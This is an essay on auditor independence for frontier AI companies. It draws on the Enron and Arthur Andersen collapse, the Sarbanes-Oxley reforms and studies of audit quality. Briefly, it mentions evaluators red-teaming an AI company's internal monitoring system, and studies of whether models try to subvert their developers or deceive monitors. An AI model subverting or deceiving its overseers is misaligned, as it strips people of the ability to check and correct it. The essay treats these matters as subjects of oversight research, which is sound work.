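# Auditor independence, scarce expertise and capture in the auditing of frontier AI companies

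## What is an audit of a frontier AI company, and what makes an auditor independent?

An audit is an examination in which a qualified outsider checks what an organisation claims about itself and reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. In the best-known kind, the financial audit, an accounting firm examines the accounts a company has drawn up, and shareholders and lenders base their decisions partly on the firm's signed opinion. Researchers, lawmakers and some AI companies now want similar audits of the safety and security claims made by frontier AI companies, the firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that develop models at or near the most capable in existence.

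An audit has three parties: a company that makes a claim and holds the evidence for it, an auditor who examines the evidence and reports on it, and everyone else who acts on the report. For an AI company, the third party includes customers, insurers, investors, regulators and people whom a failure might hurt. If nobody outside the company relies on the result, the work is consultancy, and the company pays for advice that it may ignore. Most of the difficulty with independence arises because auditors work closely with the company, and are often paid by it, for the benefit of people outside it.

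*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier AI company as two activities, both of which depend on deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors verify what the developer claims about safety and security, and they evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The second activity is included because a company that claims very little would otherwise pass easily. Several of the authors work for organisations that would do such audits, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in them, so the paper is partly a proposal from prospective auditors.

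Outsiders cannot easily check a frontier AI company for themselves. Publishing everything would do harm, because a model's weights, the numerical values learned in training that make up the model, are worth stealing, and a full description of the company's defences would help attackers get past them. The public product is also a poor guide to the company's other systems, since it may use its riskiest ones only internally or give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails. And most customers could not interpret the documents if they had them. Anthropic reasoned along these lines in October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), it gave a few outsiders deep access, and in exchange they are to share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

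### A claim to check

Suppose a frontier AI company claims that no single employee can copy or secretly alter one of its models. This claim concerns internal access controls, the rules and technical barriers that determine which employees can read, copy, change or use a company's models. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without its safeguards, and someone who altered it unnoticed could plant behaviour that every user would encounter. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

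To confirm the claim, an auditor would first have to understand how the company makes and stores its models. A company usually has several versions in several places, including checkpoints (snapshots that engineers save during training), research variants, versions tuned for particular customers, and sometimes weights stored in a customer's own data centre. The auditor needs a list of every place where a usable copy exists and a reason to believe the list is complete, which is harder to get than confirmation of any single entry. They also have to examine the training data and training code, because an employee can use these to alter a model secretly without touching the finished weights. They need to know who grants access, whether anyone can approve their own request, which administrators can override the barriers, and whether those administrators can also edit the logs that would show it.

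What the auditor would have to see follows from this:

- organisation charts, the written access policies and the current list of who holds which permissions
- request tickets and approval emails, which show how people apply the policies on an ordinary day
- system logs, and lineage records that trace each version of a model back to the one before
- past incident reports and earlier compliance reviews
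- the engineers themselves, in interviews and in walkthroughs of a real request from start to finish

Most of these items appear in Brundage and colleagues' list of what companies may provide. Understanding them requires a security specialist's knowledge of permissions and a machine-learning engineer's knowledge of training systems, and few people have both.

The claim is harder to verify because "no single employee" covers everyone. Checking a sample of employees cannot establish it, since one forgotten administrator account elsewhere would make it false. A new internal tool could also make a true claim false within a week, which is why Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them change.

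### The outside checks now in use

The most common outside check is a test of a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators giving the system a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, sorts such work by purpose. Outsiders may confirm the developer's own assessment by re-running it or reviewing its reasoning, apply their own methods, or supply expertise and labour that the developer lacks. Only the first two resemble an audit, since the third is closer to contract work. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results mean much outside the settings in which the testers obtained them. Model tests also cannot check the access-control claim, because a model's answers don't show who can copy it.

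Government institutes run similar tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The British institute's tests range from automated question sets, which take days, to expert attempts to break a model's safeguards, which can take several weeks. Before February 2025, its staff judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too immature for anyone to certify a system as safe. AI companies and evaluators gave NPR much the same answer in September 2026. A publicly funded institute has no client to please, but it still needs the company to give it access.

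Some evaluators have moved from testing models to reviewing what companies write about them. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such reviews can criticize the company's work. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report drew on a staff survey whose sample size and wording METR doubted.

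Embedded evaluation goes further by putting the outsiders inside the company. Six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, and Apollo Research is to place a team of six there for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Embedded evaluators could in principle examine access controls, but the four claims in Apollo's brief all concern whether models try to subvert their developers and whether anyone would notice.

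Security certification does cover access by employees. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, either as they stand on one date or as they operate over a period. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, against which accredited bodies certify organisations. Both are mature and widely used, and some leading AI developers already engage SOC 2 auditors. But according to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessment of the protections around model weights is far less developed. A company could have a clean SOC 2 report on its customer-facing service while the research servers that store its model checkpoints got much less attention.

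### How much assurance an audit gives

Outside checks vary widely in depth, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors take less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What may still escape the auditors | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable at once |
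| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of model internals, sample logs, decision records, interviews across teams | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several colluding parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
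| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Wholly new evasion techniques | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Only AAL-1 was feasible when they wrote, and they counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first examples. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their dates for the top two levels assume large investments that had not yet begun. They estimated that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000–$600,000 and that the top level would cost several million dollars a year, but called these estimates very uncertain.

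To check the access-control claim, an AAL-1 auditor would read the access policy, interview a few people and largely take the company's word. An AAL-2 auditor would compare policy with practice in the areas sampled, and would probably catch a careless company. Both audits might miss a copy of the weights that the company kept on undisclosed servers. METR's position at Anthropic does not fit neatly into one level. It is deeper than AAL-1, but Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture, which the full access of AAL-3 would include.

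Higher levels also require more independence from the auditor. At AAL-1, auditors disclose their conflicts of interest. AAL-2 requires them to draw revenue from several sources and adds cooling-off periods, which are waiting periods before someone who leaves a company may audit it or someone who leaves an auditor may join its client. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

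### Independence and the threats to it

Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent in fact (the profession's international ethics code calls it independence of mind) if nothing sways their professional judgement as they reach a conclusion. An auditor is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all the circumstances would not conclude that something had swayed it. An auditor can be independent in fact but not in appearance. A scrupulous auditor who owns shares in the client may report honestly, but readers would still be right to discount the report, because they cannot see into the auditor's mind. METR, for instance, takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access and free model usage from the companies, as it discloses in its *Featured Research*. Whether METR appears independent depends on how much a reasonable outsider thinks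 access is worth to an organisation that cannot work without it.

The ethics code also names five threats to independence, and each has a counterpart in AI.

The most familiar threat to independence is self-interest, where the auditor stands to gain or lose by the result. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A harsh finding could cost Accenture other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract.

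Self-review arises when auditors judge their own earlier work. In 2026 one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. Reporting those vulnerabilities does not threaten their independence. But if the same two people designed the repairs and then attested that the system worked, they would be judging their own work.

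An advocacy threat arises when an auditor argues for the client's interests. For example, an evaluator who had tested a company's model and then, at the company's request, argued to legislators that it needed no further regulation would find it hard to announce a serious flaw the next month.

Familiarity is the risk that long or close contact makes an auditor too sympathetic to the company, and embedded evaluation creates this risk almost by design. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That openness is why the arrangement might work, but over time it may also make the evaluators less willing to ask hard questions.

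Intimidation is pressure, actual or perceived, that deters an auditor from acting objectively. An AI company can most obviously intimidate an auditor by threatening to withdraw access, but it can also put pressure on the employees the auditor needs to hear from. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

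### Three problems that pull against one another

Three conditions of the trade underlie these threats. Auditors depend on the companies they examine for fees, access or both. Few people are competent to do the work; Miles Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred dedicated safety-evaluation staff worldwide. And people move between the two sides. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes and pilots audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such moves are not improper, but they reflect the problem that most people learn how AI companies work by working at them.

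Each problem has an obvious remedy, but the remedies conflict. Most of them come from accounting, which tightened its own rules after the firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. A long cooling-off period would deal with the revolving door, but it would bar the people who know most about how these companies store and protect their models. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions but never lead an audit. Many experts also hold shares in AI companies, so an outright ban on equity might leave too few people to do the job.

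In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees can be enough to put its independence in doubt. There are so few frontier AI companies that a specialist auditor could hardly stay under such a limit. It could reduce each company's share by taking on other kinds of business, or leave the work to large professional firms that already have other clients, but those firms also sell consulting to AI companies. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An auditor that refuses money from AI companies will struggle to match the salaries they pay, which gives its best people one more reason to leave for them.

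Having the state do the audits does not solve this problem. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American auditing regimes, from aviation to financial reporting, and describes a trade-off between independence and efficiency, in which the auditors with the least reason to please a company tend to be slower and less flexible. It proposes that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests and that security audits be left largely to private firms under public oversight. The access-control claim is hard to place in this division. It is a security matter, which suggests a private firm, but checking it is expensive and exposes some of the company's most sensitive information. In the paper's case studies, governments did more of the auditing themselves under those conditions.

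## Why did Arthur Andersen fail, and what did the law change afterwards?

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, a Texas energy company, from Enron's formation in 1985, according to a complaint by the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy. When Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, it was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, and Andersen was one of five firms that audited nearly all the largest listed companies. Within nine months, Andersen had given up auditing listed companies and Congress had rewritten the rules for the remaining firms. The new rules included cooling-off periods, inspection of auditors and bans on consulting, all of which people now propose for AI.

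### The audit of Enron

Enron kept losses and debts out of its accounts by dealing with special purpose entities, companies set up for one or a few transactions. It could treat such an entity as an outsider if an independent owner controlled it and kept an investment of at least 3% of its assets at risk. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that supplied this outside money. Four of the entities, known as the Raptors, promised to cover losses on Enron's investments. Fastow's partnership put $30 million into each and got it back within six months, with about $10 million in profit, which left the Raptors with little except claims on Enron's own shares.

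In October 2001, Enron's board commissioned an inquiry led by William Powers, a law school dean. The resulting *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) concluded that only Enron had a real economic stake in these transactions, so it had never passed the risk of loss to anyone else. Powers told the U.S. Senate that Enron had inflated its earnings by more than $1 billion over 15 months, over 70% of what it reported for the period.

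Andersen helped to design these arrangements and then audited them, a clear case of the self-review threat. Between 1997 and 2001 it billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on the partnership deals, on top of its audit fees. It also did much of Enron's internal auditing (a company's checks on its own books). Enron called the combination an "integrated audit", as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts and the auditor), thought Andersen's involvement from the start was an advantage.

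The self-interest threat was also large. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, with about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting.

Andersen's partners knew that Enron's accounts were risky. In February 1999 David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, briefed Enron's audit committee on the company's accounting, and wrote in his notes for the meeting that many of the practices "push limits". That May a member of the Professional Standards Group, Andersen's in-house accounting specialists, wrote to him that a partnership run by Enron's finance chief meant "Conflicts galore". Duncan agreed that the partnership was a bad idea, but asked only that Enron's chief executive, general counsel and board approve it. Andersen put Enron in its highest risk category in 1999 and 2000.

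On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and the amounts Enron kept off its balance sheet, and decided to keep the client. About a week later Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures and would issue an unqualified opinion, meaning one without reservations. Powers and colleagues criticised Andersen for not telling the committee about the partners' doubts. The committee did little to find out. None of the members interviewed by the Senate investigators had ever telephoned Andersen directly.

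Carl Bass, a specialist in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, began to complain about Enron's accounting in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. He was uneasy that Enron was using its own stock to back derivative contracts, the flaw that later caused the Raptors to fail. He also questioned a $50 million gain Enron wanted to record on a video deal with Blockbuster. Enron executives complained about him to Duncan, and Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes an Andersen executive's handwritten note: "Client sees need to replace Carl." Andersen took him off Enron in March 2001. Prosecutors later alleged that the audit team had gone directly against accounting methods the specialists had approved.

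Bass's removal is the clearest example of intimidation in the case. Enron had no formal say over who gave technical advice inside Andersen, but it complained about Bass and the firm gave in.

Familiarity is harder to document, but Enron and Andersen shared people as well as offices. Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, had worked on the Enron audit at Andersen before Enron hired him. Sherron Watkins, the Enron vice president who warned the chairman about the Raptors, was also a former Andersen accountant, and her old tie helped her warn the firm. According to Fox News, she told a former colleague there about her concerns on 20 August 2001, and Duncan was in a meeting about them the next day. In September Andersen reversed its view of the Raptors. On 16 October Enron announced a $544 million charge against earnings and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, and it was bankrupt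 within seven weeks.

### The shredding and the end of the firm

On 12 October 2001 Andersen's staff received an e-mail reminding them of the firm's policy on disposing of documents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, soon asked Enron for information. Duncan's team in Houston shredded Enron papers and deleted files until the SEC subpoenaed Andersen on 8 November.

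Andersen dismissed Duncan in January 2002 and said nobody at the firm had authorised the shredding. Duncan said he had followed the advice of the firm's lawyers. According to CFO magazine, James Greenwood, who chaired a House hearing on the shredding, said questions remained about whether Duncan was "a rogue or a scapegoat".

When plea talks between Andersen and the Justice Department broke down, prosecutors charged the whole firm with one count of obstruction of justice, as Brickey (2003) recounts in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*. Many clients left before the trial. A Houston jury convicted the firm on 15 June 2002, and Andersen stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August.

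The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction on 31 May 2005, in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The trial judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, which supported Andersen in the case, argues in its *Arthur Andersen, LLP v. United States* that the conviction depended on one in-house lawyer's edits to one memo. The reversal came too late to save the firm, as Hasnas observes in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. It did not address the quality of the audits, because the criminal case was only about the documents.

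Andersen's collapse left four firms able to audit the largest companies. In 2005, the Justice Department had a case over tax shelters against KPMG, one of the four, but it accepted $456 million and deferred the prosecution. Many observers attributed this to fear of losing another firm. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty in punishing an auditor, because so few people can audit frontier AI companies.

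### Fees, culture or plain error

Andersen's head of global auditing told a Senate committee that the firm had made a professional judgement about one partnership that turned out to be wrong, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001). That explanation is plausible for the early mistakes, as Andersen had wrongly concluded that at least one of the entities passed the 3% test.

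Andersen (2002) also dismissed the Powers inquiry as a "self-review" by which Enron's board shifted the blame to others. The criticism had some merit, because Herbert Winokur, one of the inquiry's three members, had chaired Enron's finance committee when it approved the Raptors, although he took no part in the inquiry's judgements on the board. The inquiry also saw only some of Andersen's working papers and had no power to demand more. But the most damaging evidence against Andersen is in its own e-mails and notes, which congressional committees and prosecutors obtained separately. Error also does not explain why Andersen's auditors overrode the specialists whose job was to catch errors.

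Others blamed the fees. When Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said no: "They would not last very long if they did that." According to *CFO*, Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, replied to such criticism that Enron brought in a fraction of 1% of the firm's fees. He was right on the 2000 figures, since Enron's $52 million in fees was about half of 1% of the $10 billion he gave as the firm's size. That share is far below the limits of 10% or 15% that other fields place on income from a single client. But those limits apply to the whole firm's dependence on a client, and the decisions about Enron's accounts were largely made by partners whose own work depended on keeping Enron.

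It is less clear how much the consulting mattered. Without it, Enron would still have paid Andersen $25 million a year, and Duncan would still have had reason to keep the client happy.

A third explanation is the firm's culture, specifically how it made decisions. The partners who dealt with the client could overrule the specialists, and senior colleagues who reviewed the account weighed the risk to Andersen and decided to continue. Andersen's problems went beyond Enron. In June 2001 it had paid the SEC a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, a refuse company that had overstated its profits for years. However, Andersen's rivals also sold consulting to companies they audited, so much of what looks like Andersen's culture may have been common across the industry.

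I think error best explains Andersen's first misjudgements, and fear of losing a client best explains its treatment of Bass. One case can't show how much each cause contributed, and Powers blamed failures "at many levels". But the right remedy depends on the cause, because a ban on consulting does nothing to prevent error, and better accounting rules don't protect a specialist whom the client wants removed.

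### What Congress changed

Before 2002 the accounting profession largely policed itself. State boards licensed accountants and the SEC could punish them, but the large firms handled routine checks by reviewing one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in late 2001 and looked more closely than usual at the Houston office, but Powers and colleagues noted that the review did not cover the Enron audit.

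The SEC had also tried to limit consulting by auditors in 2000. According to *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?*, an article in Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of large corporations, the accounting industry worked with senators who threatened the agency's budget. The SEC settled mainly for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors, which is how the public learned that Enron had paid Andersen $27 million for non-audit work.

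President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002. Its main provisions on auditors work as follows.

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision. The SEC appoints its five members, of whom exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants, so the profession can't hold a majority. Any firm that audits a listed company must register with the PCAOB, which writes auditing standards and can fine or bar auditors. The PCAOB inspects the audits of firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and those of other firms at least once every three years.

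Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act funds the PCAOB through a compulsory levy on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. A company can't withhold its share from an inspector it dislikes, and the PCAOB doesn't have to ask Congress for money each year, as the SEC had to when senators threatened its budget. The SEC must still approve the PCAOB's budget. The design also didn't keep audit firms at a distance from their inspectors. KPMG later obtained confidential inspection plans through people who had moved between the firm and the PCAOB.

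**Non-audit services.** Section 201 bars an auditor from selling certain services to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, design of financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, management functions, investment banking and legal services. The audit committee must approve other work in advance, including tax advice. The Act is narrower than the Senate subcommittee's recommendation, which was to ban all consulting by a company's auditor. It would have ended Andersen's internal auditing for Enron. But the banned services don't include accounting advice on a planned transaction, which is close to what Andersen sold Enron for the Raptors. Whether an auditor may give that advice depends on the SEC's broader principle that auditors may not audit their own work.

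Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to step aside after five years in a row, so that they don't grow too close to the client. Duncan had led the Enron audit since 1997, so the rule would have removed him only after the 2001 audit, and Enron was bankrupt by then. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms as well, but it ordered a study of whether they should have to.

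Section 206 sets a one-year cooling-off period for people who move from the auditor to the client. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on that company's audit for the firm during the year before the audit began. The penalty falls on the firm, which loses the client. The Act sets no waiting period for people who move from client to auditor. Causey had left Andersen about a decade before Enron collapsed, so a one-year rule would not have applied to him.

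Section 301 makes the audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, who reports to the committee instead of to management. Committee members may not accept consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. This rule would have barred Lord Wakeham from Enron's audit committee, because Enron paid him $72,000 for consulting in 2000. The ban does not obviously cover gifts to a director's institution, such as the nearly $600,000 that Enron and its chairman gave over five years to a cancer centre that two Enron directors had led.

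Section 303 also makes it unlawful for a company's officers to coerce or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading, though a quiet request to replace a specialist might not count. Section 404 requires managers to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting and, at larger companies, requires the auditor to attest to that assessment. An attestation that an AI company's access controls exist and work would be very similar, but would concern model weights instead of accounts.

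These provisions moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors, and the inspection of auditors from peer firms to a public-interest body. They did not change who pays for the audit. Each listed company still signs a contract with its auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire another firm the following year. Congress funded the inspectors through a pooled levy but left auditors dependent on fees from their clients. If the Act had been in force in 2000, Enron would have had to buy some of its consulting elsewhere, but its directors could still have hired Andersen and paid it $25 million for the audit.

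## Did audits get better after the reforms?

Inspection of auditors by an outside body probably made audits better. The evidence for the other reforms is thinner and partly contradictory. Congress imposed all the reforms in a single Act on every auditor of American listed companies, so researchers have no unaffected group of American auditors for comparison. Instead, they have had to look for places, often outside the United States, where one reform reached some auditors and not others.

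Researchers also have no direct measure of audit quality, because outsiders rarely see an auditor's work. Instead they look at things a good auditor should produce or prevent. A going-concern opinion warns that a client may not survive the coming year, and an auditor who issues one is at least willing to deliver bad news. Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and that a statistical model cannot explain from the company's ordinary business. Large ones suggest that managers are shaping the figures. Restatements are later corrections of published accounts.

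In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia checked measures like these against PCAOB inspection findings and found that several predicted deficient audits. But audits that ended in a going-concern opinion were more likely to be deficient, perhaps because weak auditors use the warning as a disclaimer. Several of the studies below treat such opinions as a sign of quality, so their results deserve somewhat less weight.

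### Consulting by auditors

The ban on many non-audit services was based on the assumption that consulting fees make auditors lenient. Two studies from 2002 tested that assumption using the first fee figures American companies had to publish, and reached opposite conclusions.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, collected fees from about 3,000 proxy statements (the documents companies send shareholders before a vote) filed between February and June 2001. Companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditor had larger discretionary accruals. They were also more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, as one would expect if managers were adjusting profits to reach them. Companies that paid higher audit fees had smaller accruals and were less likely to just meet or narrowly beat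 forecasts. Investors seemed to care a little about non-audit fees. Shares in companies that disclosed unexpectedly large ones tended to lag their peers' that day, which the researchers called "modest evidence", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*.

*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) tested whether auditors who earned more from consulting were less willing to issue a going-concern opinion, using a sample of about 1,100 companies in financial distress. It found no significant link between these opinions and consulting fees, audit fees or the total. The result held when the study looked only at unexpectedly high fees, and when it allowed for the possibility that fees and opinions influence each other. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*,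 a study of struggling manufacturers, also found no link between non-audit fees and going-concern opinions.

The two results concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. An auditor who accepts an optimistic estimate within the range that accounting rules allow runs little risk. An auditor who leaves out a bankruptcy warning can expect lawsuits and a damaged reputation if the client then goes bankrupt. DeFond and colleagues argue that these risks outweigh whatever an auditor gains by pleasing the client. Consulting fees could therefore lead auditors to grant small favours but not large ones. Enron's accounts for 2000 showed a healthy company, so a study of distressed companies would have left it out, but its inflated profits are the kind of thing that studies of accruals are meant to detect.

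Frankel and colleagues' result could arise even if auditors were perfectly strict, because fast-growing or complicated companies both buy more consulting and have larger accruals. When Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew adjusted accruals for company performance in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003), the link between consulting and accruals that raise profits disappeared.

*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) came closer to testing the ban itself. It compared companies that had restated their accounts for 1995–2000 with similar companies that had not, and separated the fees by type of service. Fees for designing financial information systems and for internal auditing, both services that Congress banned, had no significant link with restatements. Higher fees for tax advice, which Congress allowed, were associated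 with fewer restatements. Only fees for unspecified services showed some link with more restatements. The case for the ban therefore rests more on the appearance of independence, and on cases like Andersen's work on the Raptors, than on any measured harm to the average audit.

### Inspection

The Act requires the PCAOB to inspect every auditor of a company listed in the United States, including foreign ones, but some countries have barred its inspectors on grounds of sovereignty. This created the best natural experiment on inspection. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that barred them. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed less earnings management. The two groups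 did not differ before inspections began, and the later gap appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

The possibility of an inspection seems to matter, since Lamoreaux measured whether inspectors had access, not whether they visited. An actual visit may improve audits further. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied clients in 55 countries that had no American listing but shared an auditor with companies that did. These clients' audits improved after the auditor's first PCAOB inspection, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection, although the PCAOB has no authority over them. Auditors apparently changed how they worked in general, not only on the files an inspector might open.

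The PCAOB began inspecting different auditors at different times. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, used this staggered start to test whether inspections changed how strongly share prices react to unexpected profits. Prices reacted more strongly once inspections had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Evidence from large American firms is harder to get because they were all inspected, leaving no uninspected group for comparison. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, therefore used what inspectors wrote about the firms. They studied auditors' opinions on clients' internal controls, the counterpart of attestations of access controls in AI auditing. An adverse opinion means that the auditor found a material weakness, one serious enough to let a large error into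 the accounts.

One study examined 13,933 audit opinions on companies' internal controls for 2010–2013, from eight firms inspected every year and 94 inspected every three years. When the PCAOB had criticised the work on controls in a larger share of a firm's inspected audits, the firm then issued more adverse opinions than its own past record and the general trend would predict. Moving from a firm with few such criticisms (about 3% of inspected audits) to one with many (about 39%) raised the predicted chance of an adverse opinion from 2.0% to 5.2%. Criticisms unrelated to controls had no such effect, so the increase was not just a general reaction to a bad inspection report.

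DeFond and Lennox found that companies that later had to correct their accounts, and so must have had weak controls at the time, also received more adverse opinions after critical inspections. This suggests that at least some of the extra adverse opinions reflected real weaknesses rather than an effort to look strict. Audit fees also rose, at least among the firms inspected annually, which fits with auditors doing more work.

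The starting point was poor, though. Among Big Four clients whose accounts were materially wrong, the share with an adverse opinion on controls fell from 19.9% in 2005 to 3.8% in 2010, then rose to 9.0% by 2013. After three years of closer inspection, roughly nine in ten of these companies still had a clean opinion on controls that had failed. The improvement came from better testing of particular accounts. Inspectors' criticism of how auditors tested information-technology controls, which would include access permissions, had no significant effect, but they made it in only about 3% of audits, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

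Earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improve American audits, as the version published in 2017 acknowledges. Auditors told interviewers that many findings reflect differences of judgement and that inspectors lack the expertise to find what matters. The PCAOB disputes this. Even so, the foreign studies and DeFond and Lennox's study reached consistent results using different designs.

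### Rotation

Rotating audit partners has different effects from rotating audit firms. China, like the United States, makes the partners who sign an audit step aside after a fixed term. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses unusual Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor makes a client accept before the accounts are published. Outsiders normally see only the finished accounts, so adjustments give a much better view of the auditor's work than accruals do. Adjustments were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. A partner who knows that a successor will soon read the files has a reason to tidy them, and the successor has no earlier decisions to defend. There is little evidence from the study, however, about audit quality in the years between rotations.

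Italy went further and made listed companies change audit firms every nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that outgoing firms charged about 7% more than usual in their final year. Incoming firms charged about 16% less than their predecessors while working about 17% more hours, but later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. Audit quality, measured by accruals, was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

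When a company is required to change audit firms, the new firm has to learn about the company. A change of partner mostly avoids this because the firm keeps its files and staff. A new auditor of a frontier AI company would have more to learn, because it would have to trace every copy of the company's models again. The United States never required companies to change audit firms. A study that Congress ordered recommended waiting to see how the other reforms worked, and when the PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011, the House of Representatives voted to forbid such a requirement.

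### What the PCAOB's deficiency rates measure

The most quoted figure from the PCAOB's inspection reports is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. In its report on the firm BDO, the PCAOB (2026) defines such a deficiency as one so significant that, in its view, the auditor lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed.

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
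|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

The deficiency rate for all firms had risen by 11 percentage points from 2020 to 2022, according to the PCAOB (2024). Smaller firms do much worse than the Big Four. U.S. Senators Warren and Whitehouse noted in a letter to the PCAOB that BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms, both had rates above 50% in 2023. Among firms inspected every three years, the 2024 rate was 61%, according to the auditing site ciferi's account of the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

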